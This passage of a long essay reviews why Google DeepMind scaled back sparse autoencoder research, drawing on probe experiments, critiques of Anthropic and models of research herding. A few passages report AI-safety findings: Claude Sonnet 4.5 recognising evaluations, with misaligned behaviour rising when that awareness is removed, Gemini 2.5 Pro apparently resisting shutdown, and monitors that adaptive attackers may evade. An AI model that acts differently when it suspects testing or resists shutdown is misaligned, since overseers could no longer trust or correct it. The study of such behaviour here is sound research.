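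Wiblin described the probe's result to Nanda as detecting harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. If the figure comes from the probe's AUROC, Wiblin's description isn't quite right, because AUROC measures how often the probe scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one, not the share of harmful prompts it catches. Nanda added that preventing misuse is a contest with attackers, and that nobody had yet had much chance to attack probe-based monitors.

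*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the company, reports another weakness of probes. The probes were trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because harmful content may take up a small part of a long prompt, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the signal. Designs that look for the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text coped better, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google nevertheless deployed probes in Gemini. The best probes tested performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper did not test SAEs, so the trouble with long prompts gives no reason to think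 that SAEs would have done better.

### What the latents revealed about the data

SAEs did help the team notice a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before running the final comparison.

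Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and then done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison therefore understates what SAEs contributed, as Smith and colleagues pointed out. They wrote that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks without reading through the data by hand. But they also thought that simpler methods could have found the flaws. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs, for example by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages on which it was most active.

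An SAE used to find flaws in a dataset does not need to belong to the model a team wants to monitor. The flaws are in the data, so the team could inspect the dataset with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs before training a probe on that data for a larger model.

### Why the SAEs may have failed

Smith and colleagues gave four possible explanations, and guessed that a mixture of them was true:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then fail this test.
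- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE's latents may capture the underlying concepts too roughly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the classifier has to approximate them with other latents.
- The SAE may represent spurious correlations just as well as it represents the relevant concepts. Limiting a classifier to a few latents would then give it no reason to choose the right ones.

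These possible explanations have different consequences for the method. Better training might fix rough latents and missing directions. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of latents, the problem may be more basic, because people want to monitor concepts of this kind. The concept could also be vague and depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, though it would then be surprising that the linear probe worked so well on other datasets. A person could look through the latents and remove the spurious ones, which the team had in effect already done by cleaning the data.

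The test on reconstructions helps somewhat to distinguish between the explanations, because its probe could use everything in the reconstruction and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. So at least part of the failure comes from information that the SAE loses, however many concepts harmful intent involves.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. In an exchange with Nanda on X, Marks argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. In this view, the team had tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Marks preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

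Nanda answered that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should be useful for detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues conceded part of Marks's point, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. I think the experiment is weak evidence on whether SAEs recover a model's features, but fairly good evidence against using one to monitor for a danger that we can already define and label.

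### What the team concluded and what it denied

Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening but said it was not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. Other papers had reported negative results on probing, unlearning (making a model lose chosen knowledge) and steering at about the same time. Some of this evidence was not independent of DeepMind, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-authored the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

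SAEs were also found to have defects of their own. Nanda explained one, feature absorption, to 80,000 Hours using the word "elephant". A model may represent both that a word is "elephant" and that it starts with E. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents, and "elephant" already implies the first letter, so the SAE can use one fewer latent by including that information in the latent for "elephant". The latent for words starting with E then represents something like "starts with E, but is not 'elephant'", with a growing list of exceptions. Someone who relied on it to find words starting with E would miss some.

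Finally, SAEs had few successes. Most of those that included a proper comparison with baselines involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognising regular expressions, a notation for search patterns. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat the baselines should not be so hard to find. The strength of this argument depends on whether interpretability researchers had tried the right tasks. Marks thought they had often chosen badly, and Nanda agreed that the choice could be substantially better. Nanda also said that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result.

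The team concluded that SAEs, along with transcoders and other related methods, were unlikely to be a "game-changer" any time soon and plausibly never would be. It also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The team reasoned that a very large investment made most sense while SAEs seemed capable of transforming the rest of interpretability, which now looked less likely.

Smith and colleagues denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They expected the method to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and they admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix. They wanted future work to focus less on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on known defects. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a modest change to the training loss had substantially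 reduced feature absorption. The team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs "for the moment" and planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people had often misread the post as a claim that SAEs don't work, but also that he had written it "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention. The announcement was therefore partly an attempt to influence other groups, which matters when judging whether those groups later acted on their own evidence. In the exchange on X, Arthur Conmy, another of the eight, went further than the post, saying that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved to other work on model internals and to evaluations.

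### A new penalty and an unclear improvement

The post also described a new way of training SAEs, and the team's doubts about this method help to explain why they wanted practical tests. The training of JumpReLU SAEs penalises the average number of active latents, however the activity is spread among them. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. As a result, these SAEs tend to have some very frequently active latents that people can seldom interpret.

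To discourage them, the team added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. In simplified form, where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active and p₀ is a frequency that the researcher chooses:

Penalty: λ Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

With p₀ at 0.1, the two latents that each fire 10% of the time now incur a total penalty of 0.40λ, while the pair that fire 19% and 1% of the time incur 0.56λ. The change largely eliminated the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

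Whether the latents became easier to understand depended on how the team averaged the interpretability scores. The new SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU ones when latents were weighted by how often they were active, but there was no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. Smith and colleagues preferred the weighted average, because an SAE could score well on the unweighted one while explaining almost nothing. It could have a huge number of latents that each respond to one particular pair of tokens, and so have a clear meaning, while a few unintelligible latents do all the reconstruction.

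Even so, they did not know whether the new SAEs were better. The frequent latents might represent something real that nobody yet understood, or the new penalty might just split each of them into several rarer, equally obscure latents. They had not tried the new SAEs on steering or probing.

### The December 2025 account

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, revisited the decision as part of a wider change of strategy. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE research. It had measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and it believed it would have advanced much faster by testing SAEs on concrete tasks.

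The team had taken up SAEs hoping they would turn any activation into something people could read. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it felt it had learned little about whether they could. It had seen that SAEs still worked on very large models, and had found designs with lower reconstruction error. But the error never came near zero, and nobody knew how low it had to be for any given purpose. Nanda gave a similar description of the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month.

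This frank admission doesn't settle whether the team had been following others, since a group can choose a poor measure on its own. It does suggest that for some months the team's main measurements could hardly have shown that it should stop, because a new SAE can always improve on an earlier one. The claim that practical tests would have made progress much faster is a judgement made in hindsight.

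In place of the old measures, Google DeepMind proposed that researchers choose a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI safe, and a "proxy task" that gives objective feedback on today's models. A proxy task can be about understanding. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another can try to discover that goal. The team also advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and steering, and to develop complicated ones only if these fail.

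Its leading example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers computed a steering direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. DeepMind thought this was significant because researchers had hoped that SAEs would supply cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one.

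The team followed its own advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist shutdown in an experiment. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without using any method that examines the model's internals.

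The team acknowledged that concrete tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie, could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team urged researchers to keep checking whether success on the task still means progress towards the real goal. It could not rule out that more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models would succeed with more time, and wanted that work to continue alongside other approaches.

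The December post repeated the team's March position on SAEs. The team considered them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. It advised researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for that purpose instead. The team was still excited about SAE research that aims to reveal evidence of scheming in a model, and it released *Gemma Scope 2* later that month.

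## The view that the field followed prestige

Some critics think that SAEs spread mainly because of who promoted them. Anthropic's interpretability team, led by Chris Olah, had more standing than any other in the field, so when it chose SAEs, others followed. By the same reasoning, researchers who left SAE work in 2025 did so because Google DeepMind, another respected team, had announced that it was leaving. Several critics have made parts of this argument, but none has set out the whole of it.

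### Anthropic's missing baselines

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, and Casper judged in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it had fulfilled three of the predictions. The paper had found latents relevant to safety, which he counted as a proof of concept. It had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could.

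Casper also scored the paper. He added 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracted p points for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability he had assigned to it. The total was −0.74. Since the paper did three of the ten things, his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which means he had expected slightly more than it delivered. Casper both wrote the list and judged the results.

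Casper's complaint about method doesn't depend on the score. He thought Anthropic had shown hand-picked examples when it should have tested applications against baselines. A reader asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would fix a set of changes in advance, use the SAE to make them, and compare the result with fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other ways of changing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs so much computing before anyone can use it. Another reader suggested the simpler check of whether turning the flattery latent up or down changed the model's score on an existing flattery test.

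Casper thought the work got more attention than such evidence could justify, and blamed the way Anthropic presented it. The company did not submit its interpretability papers to peer review, its employees promoted each one on social media, and a *New York Times* article accompanied this paper. He began to suspect "safety washing", research that makes a company look careful without making its models safer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had falsely told the British Parliament and the White House that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models' internals, and Casper held Anthropic partly responsible. Several readers blamed Andreessen Horowitz instead, because Olah and the paper had both been clear about how much work remained. Casper called their points basically fair, but still thought Anthropic's broader claims had contributed to the misconception.

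Casper did not think SAE research was misguided, and he praised another team's work for using SAEs on practical tasks that the team had not hand-picked. One reader defended Anthropic, arguing that it mattered whether the method worked on a large model and that outsiders could not run that experiment. Another agreed with much of the criticism and wrote that people had "systematically overrated" the team's papers. If that is right, Anthropic's reputation was stronger than its evidence justified. The prestige argument depends on this, but it also depends on other researchers having chosen SAEs because of that reputation, which Casper did not try to show. His criticism reached at least one of the teams involved, since Google DeepMind later listed him among the people who had made its points about practical tasks first.

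### A history of fashions

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has made the charge of following prestige more directly. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, place SAEs at the end of a line of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The images are often too strange to interpret, and many neurons are polysemantic.
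- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of them barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
- In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset.
- In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. The explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

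Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on this record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In December 2025, commenting on Google DeepMind's account of its change of strategy, Hendrycks urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", meaning its treatment of Olah. He wrote that the approach had dominated for years and that its failure was entirely foreseeable. This was not only hindsight, because he had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in AI safety he helped write in 2021.

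Another researcher, Zach Furman, describes a similar succession from saliency maps to the study of single neurons to SAEs, but explains it differently. He argues that people trying to make models more capable can test their ideas on public benchmarks, so they soon learn which ones are bad. Interpretability has no such measure of whether someone has understood a network, so researchers can fool themselves for longer. Furman conceded that this description was perhaps a bit harsh and that SAEs might still hold some promise. The two explanations are compatible, since people who can't easily check a result have more reason to rely on the reputation of whoever produced it.

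A list of abandoned methods is weak evidence of herding, because researchers who tried promising ideas and dropped them when they failed would produce the same list. Saliency maps also fit the list poorly, since Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his own work from them. Hendrycks has an interest in the outcome too, because the article recommends representation engineering, a rival approach that he helped develop and that works with patterns of activity across many neurons.

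### A separate community

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a history that makes the prestige argument more plausible. Academics in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models since about 2016. They used probes, looked for meaningful neurons, and from 2018 had a popular workshop of their own. Olah introduced his term in 2020, when he worked on image models. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, and a second community grew up around its work. Many of its members came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, and joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival.

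Until mid-2023 this community shared most of its results on internet forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many academics did not know it existed. When its members began to publish at conferences, academics complained that they were reinventing known methods. Hendrycks's side of the dispute drew similar criticism from Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the academics' workshop, who said the representation engineering paper ignored about five years of earlier work.

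Academic researchers had already learned from earlier work that baselines matter. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, which suggested that the probes were learning the task themselves instead of revealing what the embeddings contained. A community that knew this literature well might have demanded stronger comparisons for SAEs from the start, although Anthropic's team did train an SAE on a model with shuffled weights as a control in 2023. Academics had also been enthusiastic about word embeddings and maps of a model's attention, and critics in the field pointed out the problems only after these methods had become popular, so peer review and open conferences evidently do not prevent fashions.

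Saphra and Wiegreffe come closest to making the prestige argument when they observe that Anthropic's work often sets the focus of mechanistic interpretability. They describe a "flurry" of work after *Towards Monosemanticity* and cite eleven examples from about a year, one of them Anthropic's own. They also cite papers on sparse representations by language researchers going back to 2018, which did not prompt a similar surge of work. This contrast suggests that it mattered who proposed the idea, but Anthropic's version also came with an explanation of why neurons are hard to interpret, and soon with demonstrations on a commercial model. Researchers might have taken it up about as readily if a less famous group had produced it.

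### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Following a leader can be reasonable. In 1992, economists showed in two independent papers that people who reason correctly can all make the same wrong choice.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example in which a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B and leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so they go to A too. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and reasons in the same way. All hundred end up at A, though their combined tips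 make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee mentions academics who pick "hot" topics as another possible case of herding.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call such a sequence an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). It begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on their private information. In a simple version of their model, researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a method that has a 50% chance of being worth adopting. Each has a private signal, such as the result of a quick experiment, that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

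Suppose the method is not worth adopting. The first researcher follows their own signal. The second can infer that signal from the first researcher's choice, and tosses a coin if it conflicts with their own.

| First signal | Second signal | Probability | Both reject | Both adopt | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
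| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.21 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Favourable | Favourable | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

If the first two researchers both adopt, the third should adopt as well, even with an unfavourable signal. The first two both adopt with probability 0.595 if the method is good and 0.195 if it is bad, so seeing them do so raises the chance that the method is good from 50% to about 75%. An unfavourable signal lowers this to 57%, which still favours adopting. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have adopted either way, so they learn nothing from that choice and should also adopt whatever their own signal. The same reasoning applies to every later researcher, so the hundredth sees 99 adoptions but gets evidence only from the first two.

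If the first two researchers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that each of the first five pairs differs is 0.04%. Allowing for any number of these restarts, the probability that everyone eventually adopts the bad method is 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or about 25%.

A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps each person a little, but adding more researchers makes the group very little more accurate. If three researchers instead showed one another their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong 22% of the time, which is less often than in a cascade of any length. Eleven researchers who did this would be wrong about 8% of the time.

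Each person in the cascade loses nothing by copying, but those who come later are worse off because they never learn what the copier's own experiment showed. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality and shows that everyone might agree beforehand to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices.

A leader can make the problem worse. In a model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person always follows, and so does everyone after that. If the leader is right 75% of the time and the rest 70%, the whole group relies on the leader's signal and is wrong 25% of the time. If the leader were slightly less accurate than the others, the second person would act on their own signal, and everyone later would be better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues think the best-informed people will often move first,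 since they have the least to gain by waiting. They also expect the spread of a scientific theory to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, because few scientists can check the evidence for every theory. With Anthropic as the leader, this model is close to a formal version of the prestige argument.

### How well the model fits interpretability

A cascade can occur when people see others' choices but not all the evidence behind them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all announced their SAE work publicly, so their choices were visible. Some of the evidence was hidden, because outsiders could not examine Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, and a student whose SAE project failed would often have had nothing to publish.

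But researchers publish their evidence as well as their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone can see earlier signals. People may still follow the crowd for a while, but the evidence accumulates, and enough unfavourable signals will change the group's choice. Interpretability researchers often shared evidence in this way. Nanda's 2023 replication reported the strange dead latents along with the interpretable ones, and Google DeepMind's April 2024 update described its trouble with steering.

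The cascade account fits better if we look at what the published evidence covered. Most of it concerned whether people could understand the latents and how well SAEs rebuilt activations. Little of it compared SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task. As evidence of usefulness, another paper about a better SAE mostly showed that another capable team had chosen to work on SAEs. A cascade could therefore have formed around the belief that SAEs would be useful, even while researchers shared plenty of evidence about whether they were interpretable. To confirm this, we would want to find researchers who adopted SAEs despite having private evidence against them, but neither Casper nor Hendrycks names any.

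The simple model also assumes that people choose only once and get their information without spending resources, whereas researchers can change direction and run more experiments. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect that if people had to spend resources to get information, they would stop gathering it once a cascade began. Interpretability researchers built *SAEBench* and compared SAEs with probes after SAEs had become popular, which counts against a complete cascade.

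Scientists also have a reason to avoid the crowd. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, starts from the rule that credit goes to whoever discovers something first. In the cascade model, the thousandth person to adopt a good method gains as much as the first, but a scientist who joins a crowded research programme has less chance of being first to anything. Strevens argues that this normally spreads scientists across programmes in nearly the best way, but that it can fail. If scientists are biased towards one programme, for example, crowding may slow the rush into it without cancelling the bias. Crowding may have discouraged people from joining SAE research less than usual, because each new language model or training method gave somebody a chance to be first.

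The model does match how suddenly opinion changed. A cascade contains only as much evidence as its first few choices revealed, so a small piece of public evidence can break it however many people have joined. In the example above, one unfavourable public experiment with the same 70% reliability would make the next researcher rely on their own signal again. A single announcement by a respected team could therefore end a long period of agreement. But strong evidence against a method would also change opinion quickly, so the speed of the retreat cannot show which of the two happened.

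### Other reasons to work on the same thing

Many researchers can adopt the same method without inferring anything from one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues list other causes of uniform behaviour, including punishment of those who deviate, a preference for conformity, and benefits that grow as more people do the same thing. Banerjee also sets aside the case where people copy others to convince an employer that they are right.

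Shared tools are one benefit that grows as more researchers join. Once *Gemma Scope* had provided ready-made SAEs, a student might reasonably choose to work on SAEs without believing that anyone else had good evidence for them. Unlike a cascade, this kind of agreement becomes harder to break as more people join, because the tools keep improving.

Careers and money created similar incentives to prestige. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. They report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. MATS brought in newcomers from other fields, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free pizza. Garriga-Alonso's account of Nanda's mentoring is also partly about careers. Most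 of these incentives favoured mechanistic interpretability as a whole, so they better explain why people entered the field than why they then chose SAEs.

Some SAE papers may simply have been easy to write. In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, one contributor considered it less interesting to apply SAEs to yet another model or field, or to a problem without baselines, than to work on the method's known defects or compare it with strong baselines. This complaint suggests that the easier papers were common, but it does not show how many there were.

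Researchers may also take up the same idea because they share a taste for it, even if none of them looks at what the others are doing. In December 2025 Google DeepMind said that interpretability researchers, including its own, had a strong bias towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and that this often led to poor decisions. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly suspect that mathematically minded people are drawn to the idea of a complete, nuts-and-bolts explanation.

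One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have changed a researcher's mind. Someone who took up SAEs because Anthropic had done so should have reconsidered on learning that Anthropic itself had little evidence that they were useful. The same news would have mattered much less to a student who wanted a feasible project with free tools and a willing supervisor. Few researchers have said publicly why they started, but Google DeepMind's team has said it hoped SAEs would make any activation readable. The team dates its effort from *Towards Monosemanticity*, so Anthropic clearly influenced it, but the results in that paper could have persuaded a reader who had never heard of Anthropic.

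## The view that it was a reasonable bet, dropped when tests failed

Even without Anthropic's influence, a researcher could have had good reasons to take up SAEs in 2023 and to drop them in 2025. The method was unlikely to succeed, but success would be very valuable, and the people who tried it could stop if it did badly in practical tests.

Nanda described his reasoning in roughly these terms to Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025). He said that about a year earlier he had seen "a decent chance" that SAEs were a really big deal, which was reason enough to study and improve them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from when his team was focused on SAEs, he said he was particularly excited about them, though that doesn't mean he thought they would probably work.

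Even a modest chance of success can justify working on SAEs, because a method that made any activation readable would help with almost everything else interpretability researchers want to do. In an invented example, a year of a team's work on established methods is worth 1 unit, while a year on SAEs is worth 10 units if they transform interpretability and 0.2 if they don't, since people learn something even from a disappointing method. If the chance of transformation is 20%, the year on SAEs is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.16 units on average, more than twice as much as the year on established methods. SAEs remain the better choice until the chance falls below about 8%.

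Early results also gave people reason to raise their estimates. In 2022 it was unclear whether SAEs worked even on a six-layer language model, but by mid-2024 they had produced latents that people could name in Claude 3 Sonnet. This settled the doubt about whether SAEs would work on large models. It was weaker evidence that they would transform the field, because a method that merely sorts activations into rough clusters might have scaled up too. If a transformative method was certain to scale and any other method had an even chance, this success would raise the estimated probability that SAEs were transformative from 11% to 20%.

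### Four failed tests

By March 2025, SAEs had failed four tests: Google DeepMind's own test on harmful intent, and others on probing, unlearning and steering. Smith and colleagues did not consider any single failure strong evidence against SAEs, because it was not yet clear which tasks suited SAEs best.

Four weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a researcher gives SAEs a 20% chance of transforming interpretability, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each test is twice as likely to fail if SAEs will not transform it as if they will. Each failure then halves the odds. If the tests are independent, four failures lower the odds to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. If all four tests failed for the same reason, they count as one, and the odds fall only to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

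With the invented payoffs above, the researcher should leave at 1.5% but stay at 11%, so the decision depends on how much the tests overlapped. The harmful-intent and probing studies shared two authors, and counting them as one test gives 3%. A flaw common to all SAEs of that generation could have spoiled all four tests, which would bring the figure closer to 11%. The calculation leaves out the shortage of clear successes and the few promising results that the DeepMind team listed, such as unlearning in image-generating models.

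People who had never expected SAEs to be transformative had less to revise. In the comments under the post, Marks said that many researchers had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. Marks agreed that these researchers should probably revise their views a lot. But Marks had seen SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering with rough links to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already.

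Nanda's reasons for working on SAEs changed over time. He told Clymer that he first lost faith in the idea that a model has a true set of concepts which the right SAE would decipher perfectly. His "next rationalization" was that flawed SAEs might still help with real tasks. His team tested this and changed course when the results did not impress him. The new goal was easier to test than the old one, which weakens the objection that he moved the goal when the first bet failed. Someone protecting a favourite method would more likely have moved to a goal that nobody could check. The team also published the result even though it counted against its own SAEs. However, its later admission of tactical errors suggests that it had not managed the bet well from the start.

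### Doubts in public before March 2025

Several researchers expressed doubts in public before the retreat, as we would expect if they were learning from evidence. In Google DeepMind's April 2024 update, Conmy and Nanda reported mixed results from using SAEs to steer GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They found a single latent for anger that was better than the existing anger vector on some measures and no worse on the others. But the SAE's reconstruction of a vector that steers the model towards weddings worked slightly less well than the original vector.

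At the end of that year, Nanda (2024) gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, at a NeurIPS workshop. He set out to assess how well SAEs had worked over the past year and what their biggest problems were. People who followed the field therefore had some warning, about three months before the announcement, that one of the method's best-known supporters was weighing the evidence.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create the steering test in which SAEs lost to simple baselines, wrote in 2026 that interpretability researchers agonise over their methods and minor setbacks more than people in any other area of AI. He compared them with researchers in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. After reports that supposed breakthroughs in post-training came from contaminated data, researchers in that field carried on without declaring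 a crisis.

Potts nevertheless thinks the enthusiasm for SAEs was irrational. In August 2024 Potts called the rapid convergence on them premature, because they had no record of empirical successes to justify focusing on them alone. Potts also considers the theoretical case for SAEs too shaky to make up for this, and thinks a rational field would have spread its effort over several methods. Conmy and Nanda's steering experiment doesn't refute this criticism, because a team can examine its own method carefully while too many other teams work on the same one.

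### How many people should make the same bet

Philosophers of science have studied how a field should divide its researchers between rival approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines European chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. In the morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures, and every chemist who hears the news changes sides until none are left working on phlogiston. Each chemist has followed the evidence, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because it should have people working on both theories when the evidence is so close.

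Kitcher then works out the best division for two methods of solving a problem. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. If k is 0.05, 20 people are enough to reach 63% of p. If k is 0.01, it takes 100 people. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can work. With N researchers in total, the number who should work on method 1 is then

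n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

and if this comes to N or more, everyone should.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, SAEs have a 20% chance of transforming interpretability, some alternative has a 10% chance, and k is 0.05. If everyone works on SAEs, the field's chance of success is 19.9%. The best division puts 57 people on SAEs and 43 on the alternative, which raises the chance to 27.7%. Those 43 would be working on a method they consider half as promising. Kitcher thinks this is reasonable only when they see themselves as members of a community, since each of them alone would do better to choose the stronger method.

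Personal ambition, like altruism, can lead scientists to divide their work between methods. Kitcher also considers scientists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of getting. As in Strevens's argument about credit, some choose the less popular method because they would share it with fewer rivals. In the example, 72 end up working on SAEs and 28 on the alternative, which gives the field a 27.0% chance of success, almost as high as under the best division.

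The way science actually rewards researchers may work less well for interpretability. Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that giving all the credit to whoever is first is especially efficient when a second success would add little. But *Herding and the quest for credit* points out that two cures for a disease can do more good than one if they help partly different patients. Methods for checking whether a model is deceptive are probably like this, since one may catch what another misses. Nanda similarly told 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods. If so, researchers who compete to be first would put too little effort into second methods.

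Strevens uses "herding" for any case where far more people work on a research programme than would be best, whatever their reasons for joining, so a field can herd even if nobody copies anybody. Even if each team made a sensible bet on SAEs, the field as a whole could still have over-invested.

Kitcher's formula also applies to the retreat. The table combines the formula with the update from the four failed tests and keeps the alternative's chance at 10%.

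| Chance that SAEs transform interpretability | SAE researchers out of 100 if k = 0.05 | SAE researchers out of 100 if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before the tests | 57 | 85 |
| 11%, if the four tests count as one | 51 | 55 |
| 1.5%, if the tests are independent | 31 | 0 |

Even after the most pessimistic update, nearly a third of the field should stay with SAEs if methods improve quickly with effort, but everyone is justified in leaving if they improve slowly. Nobody has measured these quantities for interpretability, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many people should have worked on SAEs in 2024 or 2026. The formula does show that a field has more reason to keep working on a second approach when it has many researchers, when small teams can make real progress, and when the second approach is not hopelessly behind.

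Kitcher also studies methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. One person who switches may accomplish nothing, but the head of a laboratory can move the whole group. Small teams could make progress with probes and steering vectors, but before *Gemma Scope* they could hardly afford to train SAEs for every layer of a modern model. This is a reason for some concentration on SAEs in 2023 and 2024. It also means that a team the size of Google DeepMind's could get a neglected alternative started by moving to it together.

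### Losing a good method too early

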